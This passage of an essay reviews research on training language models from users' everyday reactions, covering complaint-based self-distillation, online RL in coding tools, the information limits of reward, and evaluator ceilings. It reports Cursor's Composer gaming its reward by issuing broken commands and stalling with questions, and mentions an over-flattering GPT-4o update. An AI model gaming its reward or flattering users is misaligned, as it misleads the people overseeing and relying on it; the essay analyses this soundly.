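In a control to measure how much the users' words contributed, the model wrote its new answers from scratch, without seeing the complaint. An AI judge compared each version of the model with ChatGPT on conversations held back from training. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons, the control 46.3% and the model that had read the complaints 52.0%. So 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained did not depend on the users' words. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the scores were 21.3, 50.0 and 51.2, so the words added only 1.2 points.

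The rest of the improvement can't be attributed to the users' verdicts alone, because a reward model also filtered the rewrites. Without this filter, the method gained only 2.5 points on the users' own conversations and 3.3 on standard tests, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with it. Such reward models usually learn from deliberate comparisons of answers. Much of the improvement therefore depended on explicit judgements collected earlier, as well as on everyday conversation.

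Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate reward model. Their method, a form of self-distillation, uses the model's own ability to understand a complaint:

1. The model answers a request x with a series of tokens y, and the user sends another message, o.
2. The program gives the same model the request again, with the user's later message attached as a hint.
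3. It calculates how probable each token of the old answer would have been with the hint.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

The score for the i-th token is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍before i₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍before i₎) ]

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the hint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the probability of the comma from 0.60 to 0.03. "YES" then scores +0.05 and the comma scores −3.0, so training leaves "YES" almost unchanged and discourages the extra words after it. A single low score for the whole reply would have counted against "YES" too. If the user's next message is unrelated, such as a sum, the scores are close to zero and the model learns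 almost nothing from it.

This solves much of the problem of working out which part of an action a person objected to. But it works because the pretrained model can already interpret the complaint and, when asked, produce the behaviour that satisfies it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) turns the verdict into a single number and the instruction into a score for each token, and reports significant gains from combining the two.

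### New abilities or a better fit?

For everyday feedback to produce general intelligence, a model trained on it must get better at tasks unlike those in the logs. The table below shows scores before and after training, which can be compared only within a row because the teams tested their models differently.

| Method and model | Chat answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Maths (MATH-500) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
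|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1 → 41.3 | 78.7 → 82.1 | 49.6 → 51.6 | 48.0 → 48.9 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, logs selected for feedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | – | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, random logs | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | – | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The largest gains were on chat answers, where an AI judge decides which of two replies is better. Scores for knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. On a separate test of difficult maths and coding requests, the Qwen model improved from 14.0 to 15.5 after training on the selected logs but fell to 13.4 after training on the random ones. A smaller Qwen model gained 8 points on chat answers and lost 1 on the difficult requests. These models mostly learned to give answers in the form people wanted.

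The improvement in maths reported by Peng and colleagues is the best sign of something more, because only a score passed from users to the learner. But WildReward is a pretrained Qwen3 model that may well be better at maths than the Llama model it was scoring, so it could have identified correct solutions using what it learned in pretraining. The conventional reward model in the comparison had a different base model, so the experiment can't separate the users' contribution from the effect of Qwen's pretraining.

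Jin and colleagues report a larger gain in reasoning, from 26.5% to 31.8% on average over four benchmarks, including science questions outside the mathematics used in training. But the users were simulated, and their comments, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", were based on labels that people had deliberately given to 10,000 faulty solutions. The experiment shows that pointing to a mistake, without saying how to fix it, can improve reasoning quite broadly, but not that ordinary users can find the mistake.

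*Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could learn from reactions that arrive several messages late. A second model reads the later conversation and scores the agent's action on five aspects, including whether the agent understood the request and did the work well. The agent then recalls the experiences that proved most useful. Its success rate rose from 63.0% to 82.6% over 15 passes through the same 500 software tasks, but no live users took part, so the result is not evidence about everyday feedback.

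Everyday feedback is much better at fitting a model to a person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the model trained by Kleine Buening and colleagues beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers suddenly reversed the user's tastes, the model adapted again. This partly answers the worry that a learner with a single reward would adapt slowly to changed priorities, at least for priorities about style.

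### When corrections make a model worse

Liu and colleagues tested verdicts and corrections separately. They took 20,000 conversations at a time and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers for two weaker models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate. Some sets covered random conversations, and others only answers that users had disliked. For the disliked answers, GPT-4o-mini either saw the user's complaint or didn't. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench of longer, harder requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat data:

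| What the model imitated | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

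Training on which answers users disliked helped one model on the short questions, hurt the other, and helped neither on the hard ones. Training on the content of the complaints helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the hard ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns from complaints to guess what people have left unsaid, while users already state clearly what they want in the WildBench requests. For example, if many people complain that a summary leaves things out, a model may learn to write long summaries even for someone who asked for three lines.

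Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is good but the tests are flawed. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, and checked whether each revision fixed the problem. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised a large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%. An AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. An AI judge also scored the models that Liu and colleagues trained, so it may have missed some of their improvement.

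The reply is only partly convincing. The check on real conversations measured whether the revision followed the feedback, which favours the model that had read the feedback, and its results agreed poorly with human annotators. On artificial errors with known solutions, the check agreed well with annotators, and feedback helped there too. More importantly, these models revised one answer and did not learn from doing so. A complaint that is very useful for fixing the letter to the council can still teach a model the wrong lesson for the next letter.

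Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason why this would happen. They had a model sort real complaints, and only 48% contained a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has corrected the answer for herself. If a developer trains on her correction without knowing who gave it, other people will get worse recipes. Their results also suggest that feedback adds less as models improve, because the large model could fix far more of its errors without help.

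Differences between users can improve training as well as add noise. Jin and colleagues got better results from many users than from few with the same amount of data, and so did Peng and colleagues. Reactions from a large population are better for learning what makes an answer good, although a household's own reactions are best for learning what that household likes.

### Products that learn from their users

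Some companies already train models on live use, especially in coding tools, where the software can see what happens to each suggestion. Cursor, a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its reward with a simple version: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if not, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion is worth

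0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. This is everyday human reward in nearly pure form, since the programmer is just trying to write code and supplies no correction. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same for the same amount of work. The model had mainly learned when to keep quiet. That makes for a better tool, and the owner who waved her assistant off during a phone call would appreciate it, but it is hardly a new ability to program.

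Cursor also applies the approach to Composer, an agent that does longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which they collect users' reactions, retrain the model, test it and release it. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are modest gains on top of training in simulated coding environments, which remains the main way to build such models.

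The signal also had gaps that Composer learned to exploit. The training system at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and fixed them. A household assistant could similarly learn to postpone jobs if its owner frowns only at the ones it has done.

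The method with the largest reported gain relies least on evaluation. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code completion model at Tencent Cloud on what programmers did with its suggestions. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and then records the code that now lies between those two parts. Another model trims this code to the length of one suggestion, further checks remove faulty examples, and the completion model learns to produce the trimmed code directly. Some examples teach it to suggest nothing. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of code that the model wrote rose from 35.2% to 38.3%.

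The improvement carried over to programmers outside Tencent, whose acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had not just learned the habits of the company's staff. But the task was still code completion, and Dong and colleagues deliberately put less emphasis on standard programming tests. The programmer's final code is also a demonstration, like the owner's moving the tomatoes to the bowl. It is an imperfect signal because, as they acknowledge, people sometimes leave a quick hack in place.

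Companies also use people's reactions to choose between finished models. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for its coding assistant and tests them, ending with live comparisons among users. This resembles Turing's plan to compare child machines and keep the better learners. The result is again a model better suited to its job. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new completion model.

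Outside coding, there is less evidence of whether an answer worked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will respond to a chatbot's message with a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated strongly with the real rate (r = 0.95). But the researchers recommend using it only alongside checks for accuracy and helpfulness, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

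### Silence and polite thanks

Most answers get no reaction, and systems handle this differently. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's approach that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. That is reasonable in an editor, though the programmer may have stepped away. In conversation, silence is as hard to interpret as an abandoned task, and Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of 20,000 conversations because they ended after the first answer.

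An assistant that learns from its users' reactions can get worse if politeness is mistaken for approval. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested a small assistant that trained every night on its user's reactions. Each day it attempted 30 new shopping tasks, and a simulated user responded in words. A separate model, which saw the request and the reaction but not the work, judged which attempts had succeeded, and the assistant trained on those. One version of this judge mistook polite remarks such as "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for approval. Three of the five assistants that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training, because they had learned to repeat their failures. Across 97 two-week runs, assistants did worse the more failed attempts their training data included, with a correlation of −0.81.

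An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. It worked well for shopping, where the user could see what the assistant had bought. In a customer service simulation, where customers saw only the conversation, it read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it approved, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. An owner will likewise thank an assistant that says it has cancelled her gas contract, whether or not it has.

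Learning only from clear reactions also left the assistants with few to learn from. With the improved judge, four of the five shopping assistants performed almost as well as one that knew the true outcomes, but only for two weeks. The assistants slowly got worse even though the lessons remained accurate, and by day 60 they did no better than assistants that had judged their own work and ignored the user.

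## How much a stream of judgements can teach

Even if ordinary life supplied reactions all day long, each would carry very little information. A frown, used as reward, comes to a single number. Turing wrote that if rewards and punishments are the only link between teacher and pupil, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". He imagined a child who would end up "very sore indeed" from having to discover the poem "Casabianca" by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no".

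The poem's first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. Identifying one letter out of 26 takes about 4.7 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so the line takes about 127, and roughly half of the answers would be blows. A child who already knew English would need far fewer, because few letters can sensibly follow "burning d".

### The limit in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a decoder reads the answer correctly with probability p, each judgement carries

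1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) measures the uncertainty that remains about a judgement after decoding. A perfect decoder leaves none, so the judgement provides the full bit that Turing's limit allows. At 90% accuracy it provides 0.53 bits, and at 75%, a realistic figure for faces or brain activity, it provides 0.19. At 50% it provides no information.

An owner who reacted to her assistant every five seconds for 16 hours a day would make 11,520 judgements a day, or 4.2 million a year. At 75% accuracy, a year of these judgements would carry about 0.8 million bits, or 0.1 megabytes, which is less than one photograph from a phone. At the same accuracy, a billion people who each gave ten judgements a day would supply about 86 gigabytes a year.

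Real totals would be much lower, because people don't react that often and because many of their reactions are predictable. A yes-or-no answer carries a whole bit only if both answers were equally likely. If the owner approves of 95% of what the assistant does, a judgement read at 75% accuracy carries 0.04 bits instead of 0.19. Someone playing Twenty Questions can choose questions that halve the possibilities, but an assistant usually can't. Suppose the tomatoes are equally likely to belong in any of 64 places in the kitchen. A frown when the assistant tries the fridge rules out one place and gives 0.02 bits, while "In the bowl, please" identifies the right place and gives 6 bits. The difference shows why Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels.

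The totals are also correct only if every judgement is about a new question. Two independent readings of her answer to the same question carry 0.33 bits, not 0.38, and even a thousand readings can't carry more than 1 bit. A billion people would spend much of their time judging the same things, such as long-winded answers and wrong opening hours, so their 86 gigabytes would shrink considerably. A finer scale would help a little, since five levels of approval can carry up to 2.3 bits if people use all five equally often. But a learner gets all the information in a judgement only if it can identify which action the person was judging.

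### Next to a pretraining corpus

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the pretraining data of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses an estimate of about 3 bits of information per token. On that estimate, ten trillion tokens hold 30 trillion bits, or nearly 4 terabytes. A billion people would need about 44 years to supply that much information through their judgements, even if they never repeated themselves. The single household's judgements amount to about 260,000 tokens a year, roughly the length of two novels, so it would need 38 million years.

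However, a bit of text and a bit of reward are not equally useful for a given task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reward training gives a language model very little information, yet can produce large improvements within a few hundred steps. The essay's explanation, which it labels speculative, is that pretraining uses its bits to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a task succeeds, while a reward concerns only that success.

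Some successful training runs have used very few bits. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. To test whether so little information could be stored in few adjustable numbers, the researchers froze the model's eight billion and trained only an add-on with three million. This worked as well as training the whole model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known early reasoning model, on about 5.3 million attempts, and so at most about 5.3 million bits.

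The household looks much better by this measure. In a year its judgements would carry more than twice as many bits as the mathematics run, and there would be nearly as many judgements as attempts by DeepSeek's model. If a pretrained model needs only a few million well-targeted bits, the amount of information in everyday judgements does not rule out the middle claim. According to the same essay, however, reward can solve tasks that need a small change to the model, but not "learning language from scratch".

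### What practice and observation add

Turing's limit applies only to what the learner gets from reward. It can also watch its surroundings and practise, and neither takes up the evaluator's time. The classic demonstration is an experiment from 2017, in which Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI describes the procedure:

1. The robot starts by moving at random.
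2. From time to time a person sees two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. The robot practises to earn a higher score from the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

About 900 choices were enough, and the person made them in less than an hour. They supplied at most about 900 bits, which would fit into a single text message, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) says a person had to review about 0.1% of the behaviour.

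The robot learned its goal from the person's choices and learned through practice how its body responds to each movement. The reward model could score every moment of those 70 hours, but its only information about the person's wishes came from the 900 choices and whatever its designers had built in. This approach works well when the goal is easy to recognise and the skill is hard to describe. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

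Leike and colleagues report that the method failed completely on the Atari games Qbert and Breakout, although it reached superhuman results on the driving game Enduro. In Pong, when people stopped giving feedback early, the program ended up hitting the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. It had reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model overestimated their value. A few hundred judgements may therefore be enough to teach one skill only if people keep giving them as the program's behaviour changes.

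A system also has to be able to practise quickly and often. The simulator ran much faster than real time, and AlphaZero could play Go against itself as often as its designers liked. An assistant can draft letters all night for a reward model to score, but it can't go through a thousand breakfasts in its owner's kitchen in that time.

Models can learn a good deal from observation without any reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models expert demonstrations of tasks such as online shopping. At each step, the model also tried its own actions and saw the results, such as an error message after an invalid date, without being told whether an action was good. A small Llama model that learned to predict these results before copying the experts had a 60% success rate in a simulated shop, compared with 42% for copying alone. Reward training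 without first using demonstrations or this kind of experience did worst on all three tasks where the researchers tried it.

Without pretraining, systems that learn from reward need far more practice. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) reports that a standard algorithm usually stops improving after fewer than ten billion steps. With more than a million copies of the environment running at once, it kept improving for up to a trillion steps. An assistant that took one action every five seconds, 16 hours a day, would need almost 240,000 years to take that many.

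### Does reward add ability or bring it out?

Under the middle claim, a model learns most of what it knows from pretraining, so the claim depends on whether training with rewards can add to that. Researchers have disputed this since 2025, nearly always by studying rewards for answers that can be checked.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

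1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training makes the model succeed at the first attempt, it has only made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using Qwen2.5 and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained one. In one run, training made the model more reliable on its training problems, raising its success rate with a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but it then solved fewer of them within 256 attempts.

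Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

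A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), supports this, at least for short training. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Even before reward training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement came from better answer formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

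The first reply was that training had been too short or too narrow. An earlier project, ProRL, trained a model for thousands of steps, and its developers argued that it could then solve some problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem. With 512 attempts per problem, it started improving again. The explanation is partly mathematical. An update raises the probability of correct answers that the model has just produced, but it can lower the probability of correct answers that the model didn't happen to produce. With more attempts, the model misses fewer correct answers. This result shows that a plateau need not be a fixed limit. It is weaker evidence of new ability, because scores could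 also rise after a plateau if training only made rare successes common.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspected that the usual order of training was to blame, in which developers show a model worked solutions before starting reward training. They pretrained their own one-billion-parameter model and applied rewards at different stages. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reward training raised its success on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, although some of these early runs did not improve at all. Reward training without worked solutions first raised the model's success with both one attempt and 32. When the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reward training raised its success with one attempt but slightly reduced it with 32. But improvement is much easier to show with 32 attempts than with the 256 or 1,024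 used in other experiments, so some apparently new solutions may only have been rare before.

### Building new procedures from old steps

The best evidence that reward can add ability comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small model on an artificial language where they knew every rule and could check every step. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", the model can simplify "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". It could also learn to go straight from "bae" to "a", a valid shortcut that never appeared as a single step in pretraining.

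The researchers then gave the model problems that it could not solve one rule at a time within the permitted length, so it needed shortcuts. Its only reward was 1 for a properly formatted answer that ended in the right symbol and 0 for anything else. Before reward training, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems within 1,024 attempts and none of those in the two hardest groups. After training, it could solve problems in those groups within 16 attempts. It first got better at using single rules. It began using shortcuts more often after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about 12,500 it used them more than single rules. By the end, it was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

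Reward training seems to have done more than make existing solutions more likely, since no realistic amount of sampling would have found complete solutions to the hardest problems. Pretraining still mattered a great deal. When the researchers changed the pretraining data so that simplifying steps rarely followed one another, reward training never reliably produced shortcuts, even when such steps were just as frequent overall. The pretraining data needed to include short chains of steps that the model could later compress.

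Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After they taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time, it rarely solved the longer problems, even with 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

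The two sides of the dispute turn out to be compatible. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reward depends on what the model can already do, and tests this with two operations on five-digit numbers. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught small models each operation separately, until they were almost perfect, and then used reward to teach them sequences of two to four operations. Some of the models first saw a few worked examples of such sequences. These are the success rates with one attempt, in per cent, before and after reward training:

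| Worked examples of sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Both Qwen models had every skill they needed, but without worked examples they never produced a complete correct sequence, and they learned nothing from reward. Gemma did learn from reward without worked examples, but it had already solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these few successes were enough to learn from. Models that had learned only the first operation, and had seen no sequences, stayed at zero.

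Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails under group relative policy optimisation, the method that favours answers with above-average reward. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average, so no answer is favoured. Across five models, ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. Cai and colleagues then had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on these, and continued with rewards. The teacher's solutions supplied new methods, which the model used during reward training. After three rounds of this, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than in the original models.

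### What carries over to human reward

Human reward can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs, but a person can reward a failed attempt. A test suite may give 0 to all 16 versions of a program, while someone watching a robot flail can still say which clip looks slightly more like a backflip. The 2017 robot didn't have to produce a backflip by luck before it could start learning. Human judgement could therefore lead a learner to solutions it would never find with a pass-or-fail test, as long as the evaluator can recognise progress. An owner can see that a half-tidied kitchen is better than an untidy one, but she may not know which of two wrong diagnoses of the boiler is closer to the truth.

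Noise is a bigger problem for human reward. New abilities start from rare successes, and an unreliable decoder is as bad at finding these as at finding a good assistant's rare mistakes. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the decoder reads the owner's reaction correctly 75% of the time. It will report approval for about 250 of the failures, so only about one in 330 reported approvals will be for a real success. A proof checker would pick out the one correct attempt. Repeated judgements can average out the errors, but only if the learner can repeat an action it has managed just once.

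The number of attempts is another obstacle. BroRL used 512 for every problem, and nobody will react to 512 versions of a letter to the council. A reward model could judge most of them by predicting what the owner would think, as in the backflip experiment. But its predictions are likely to be least reliable for solutions unlike anything she has judged before, which is where a new ability would show up.

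Evidence from human reward also needs a control that most studies of everyday behaviour lack. In its survey of the dispute, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites findings that even spurious rewards can improve the Qwen2.5-Math models. A model that improves after training on its users' reactions may therefore have improved just as much with random rewards. A simple check is to train a second copy of the model with the reactions shuffled among the answers, then compare the two. Jin and colleagues ran a related control on users' complaints, and much of the improvement remained when the model couldn't read the complaints.

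### The strong claim and the middle claim

All this counts heavily against the strong claim. A learner without pretraining would have to acquire language from a signal that carries perhaps 0.1 megabytes a year in a very talkative household. Partial credit would not help it much either, because no string of random letters is noticeably closer to a tax return than another, whereas some random movements can look slightly more like a backflip than others.

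The learner could avoid Turing's limit by watching and listening. But if it learned English by predicting what people were about to say, its English would not have come from human reward.

The middle claim is better supported. A few million bits can greatly improve a pretrained model, and the experiments with artificial languages and logic circuits show that a model trained with reward can learn to combine familiar steps into procedures it practically never produced before. If pretraining supplies the steps for most of what people do, reward could teach a model to do much of it. Somebody has to supply any missing steps by demonstration or further pretraining, and the middle claim allows only pretraining before the reward.

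However, nearly all of this support comes from exact, automatic rewards, and the gains in reasoning from everyday conversations have been small so far. Researchers could find out with fairly few resources how much of the difference is due to noise. They could repeat the circuit experiment with a reward that is wrong a quarter of the time and check whether the model still finds its shortcuts.

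## Whether the evaluator's ability sets a ceiling

Even if a decoder reads the owner's judgement perfectly, the judgement can be wrong. Suppose her boiler keeps cutting out in cold weather, and the assistant can suggest two remedies. Replacing the thermostat sounds sensible, so she approves of that suggestion 80% of the time, but it would fix the boiler only 20% of the time. Pouring warm water over a plastic pipe outside the house sounds silly, so she approves of it only 30% of the time, but it would work 90% of the time, because the boiler drains through that pipe, which has probably frozen. If her reaction to the suggestion is the reward, the assistant learns to recommend replacing the thermostat, and more data makes it do so more reliably.

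Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to training machines on human prejudgement, which is a person's verdict on an action before its consequences are known. For example, an expert prejudges a health assistant's advice by rating it without seeing what it does to the patient. They argue that relying on such verdicts usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the learner can't discover a better strategy if its rater doesn't appreciate it.

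They support this with examples rather than an experiment. Both examples are programs that did not need a person to judge their next step promising. AlphaZero found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

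### Judging after the consequences

Silver and Sutton would replace prejudgement with grounded rewards, which measure what an action caused. An assistant that teaches Spanish could learn from exam results, and one that designs materials could learn from their measured strength. They also count some human feedback as grounded, such as a person's report of whether a cake tasted good, how tired they feel after exercise or how much their head hurts. They expect an assistant to help people more by learning from such reports than from an expert's opinion of the recipe, the exercise programme or the treatment.

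So their objection does not apply to all human reward. Someone eating a cake can judge it without knowing how to bake, and a learner could come to bake better than any of its tasters.

Ma and Narayanan (2026) use the word "grounded" more broadly. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, they argue that a machine can tell good from bad only through something outside its own symbols, such as people's preferences between answers. The owner's approval of the thermostat is also grounded in this sense, because it gives the assistant a target outside itself, even though the owner is wrong about boilers. The narrower sense is the one that matters for the ceiling.

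Everyday reactions can be of either kind:

| Reaction | What the person knows by then | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| She winces at a plan to drive through the night | Only the plan | Prejudgement |
| Her face relaxes as a headache eases | That the pain has gone | Grounded |
| She laughs at a joke | How funny she found it | Grounded |
| She frowns at tomatoes in the fridge | Where they are, but not how they will taste | Prejudgement |
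| She thanks the assistant for saying it has cancelled her gas contract | Only what the assistant told her | Prejudgement |
| She swears at the next gas bill | That the contract is still running | Grounded |
| A programmer accepts a suggested line of code | How the line looks | Prejudgement |
| The programmer keeps the line for a month | Usually, whether it works | Partly grounded |

The same reaction can be grounded for one goal but not for another. A person's relief from a headache is good evidence that a tablet stopped the pain, but not that they should keep taking tablets instead of getting new glasses. Enjoying a cake shows that it is tasty, but not that it is healthy.

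An error-related potential occurs so soon after an event that it can be grounded in the outcome only if the outcome is visible immediately, which it isn't for a travel plan or a tax return.

Everyday reactions have an advantage over paid ratings because the people who react often live with the results. A rater who compares two recipes probably never eats either dish, while the assistant's owner eats what it cooks. This is a good reason to prefer everyday reactions, provided that the learner waits for those that come after people have experienced the results.

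Waiting is difficult, however. Suppose the owner thanks the assistant for a plausible but wrong tax return (+1), and 240 days later an angry reaction to a letter from the tax office counts as −10. If the discount factor is 0.99 per day, the wrong return is worth

1 − 10 × 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.90 = +0.10

so training still encourages it. With a discount factor of 0.999 it is worth about −6.9, so training discourages it, provided that the assistant can still connect the letter with the return after eight months.

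### Letting satisfaction choose what to measure

Silver and Sutton sketch a way to combine human judgements with measured outcomes. A neural network takes in the assistant's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, changing which measurements count and how much.

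For example, an assistant that runs the heating could have the reward

reward = w × comfort + (1 − w) × savings

where thermometers supply the comfort score, the gas meter supplies the savings, and w is a number from 0 to 1. Learning happens at two levels:

1. At the lower level, the assistant tries different settings and learns which ones earn the most reward for the current w.
2. At the upper level, the system changes w to make the owner more satisfied. If she complains that the house is cold, w goes up. If she groans at the bill, it goes down.

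If the owner reacts once a week, the upper level gets 52 judgements a year, while the lower level gets more than half a million measurements from a reading every minute. This uses her scarce judgements much better than asking her to react to every setting. She also doesn't need to understand heating controls, so the assistant could become far better at running them than she is.

The scheme still depends on what it measures and what she notices. If the assistant saves money by letting damp spread behind a wardrobe, and no sensor measures damp, neither level will detect the problem until she moves the wardrobe. The scheme also assumes that the assistant can't raise her satisfaction in other ways, such as by flattering her.

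It is debatable whether this counts as human reward. Silver and Sutton note that one can treat the person's grounded feedback as the overall reward, and the measurements as an internal reward that the system constructs to increase it. On that view, the network is a reward model that takes sensor readings as input, and the scheme is compatible with the middle claim. But if the owner asks for help with Spanish and the network returns her exam results, the examiners do the judging, and the scheme supports only the weak claim. The heating example seems closer to human reward, because the owner's reactions determine what the assistant aims for.

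### Can people reward what they couldn't do themselves?

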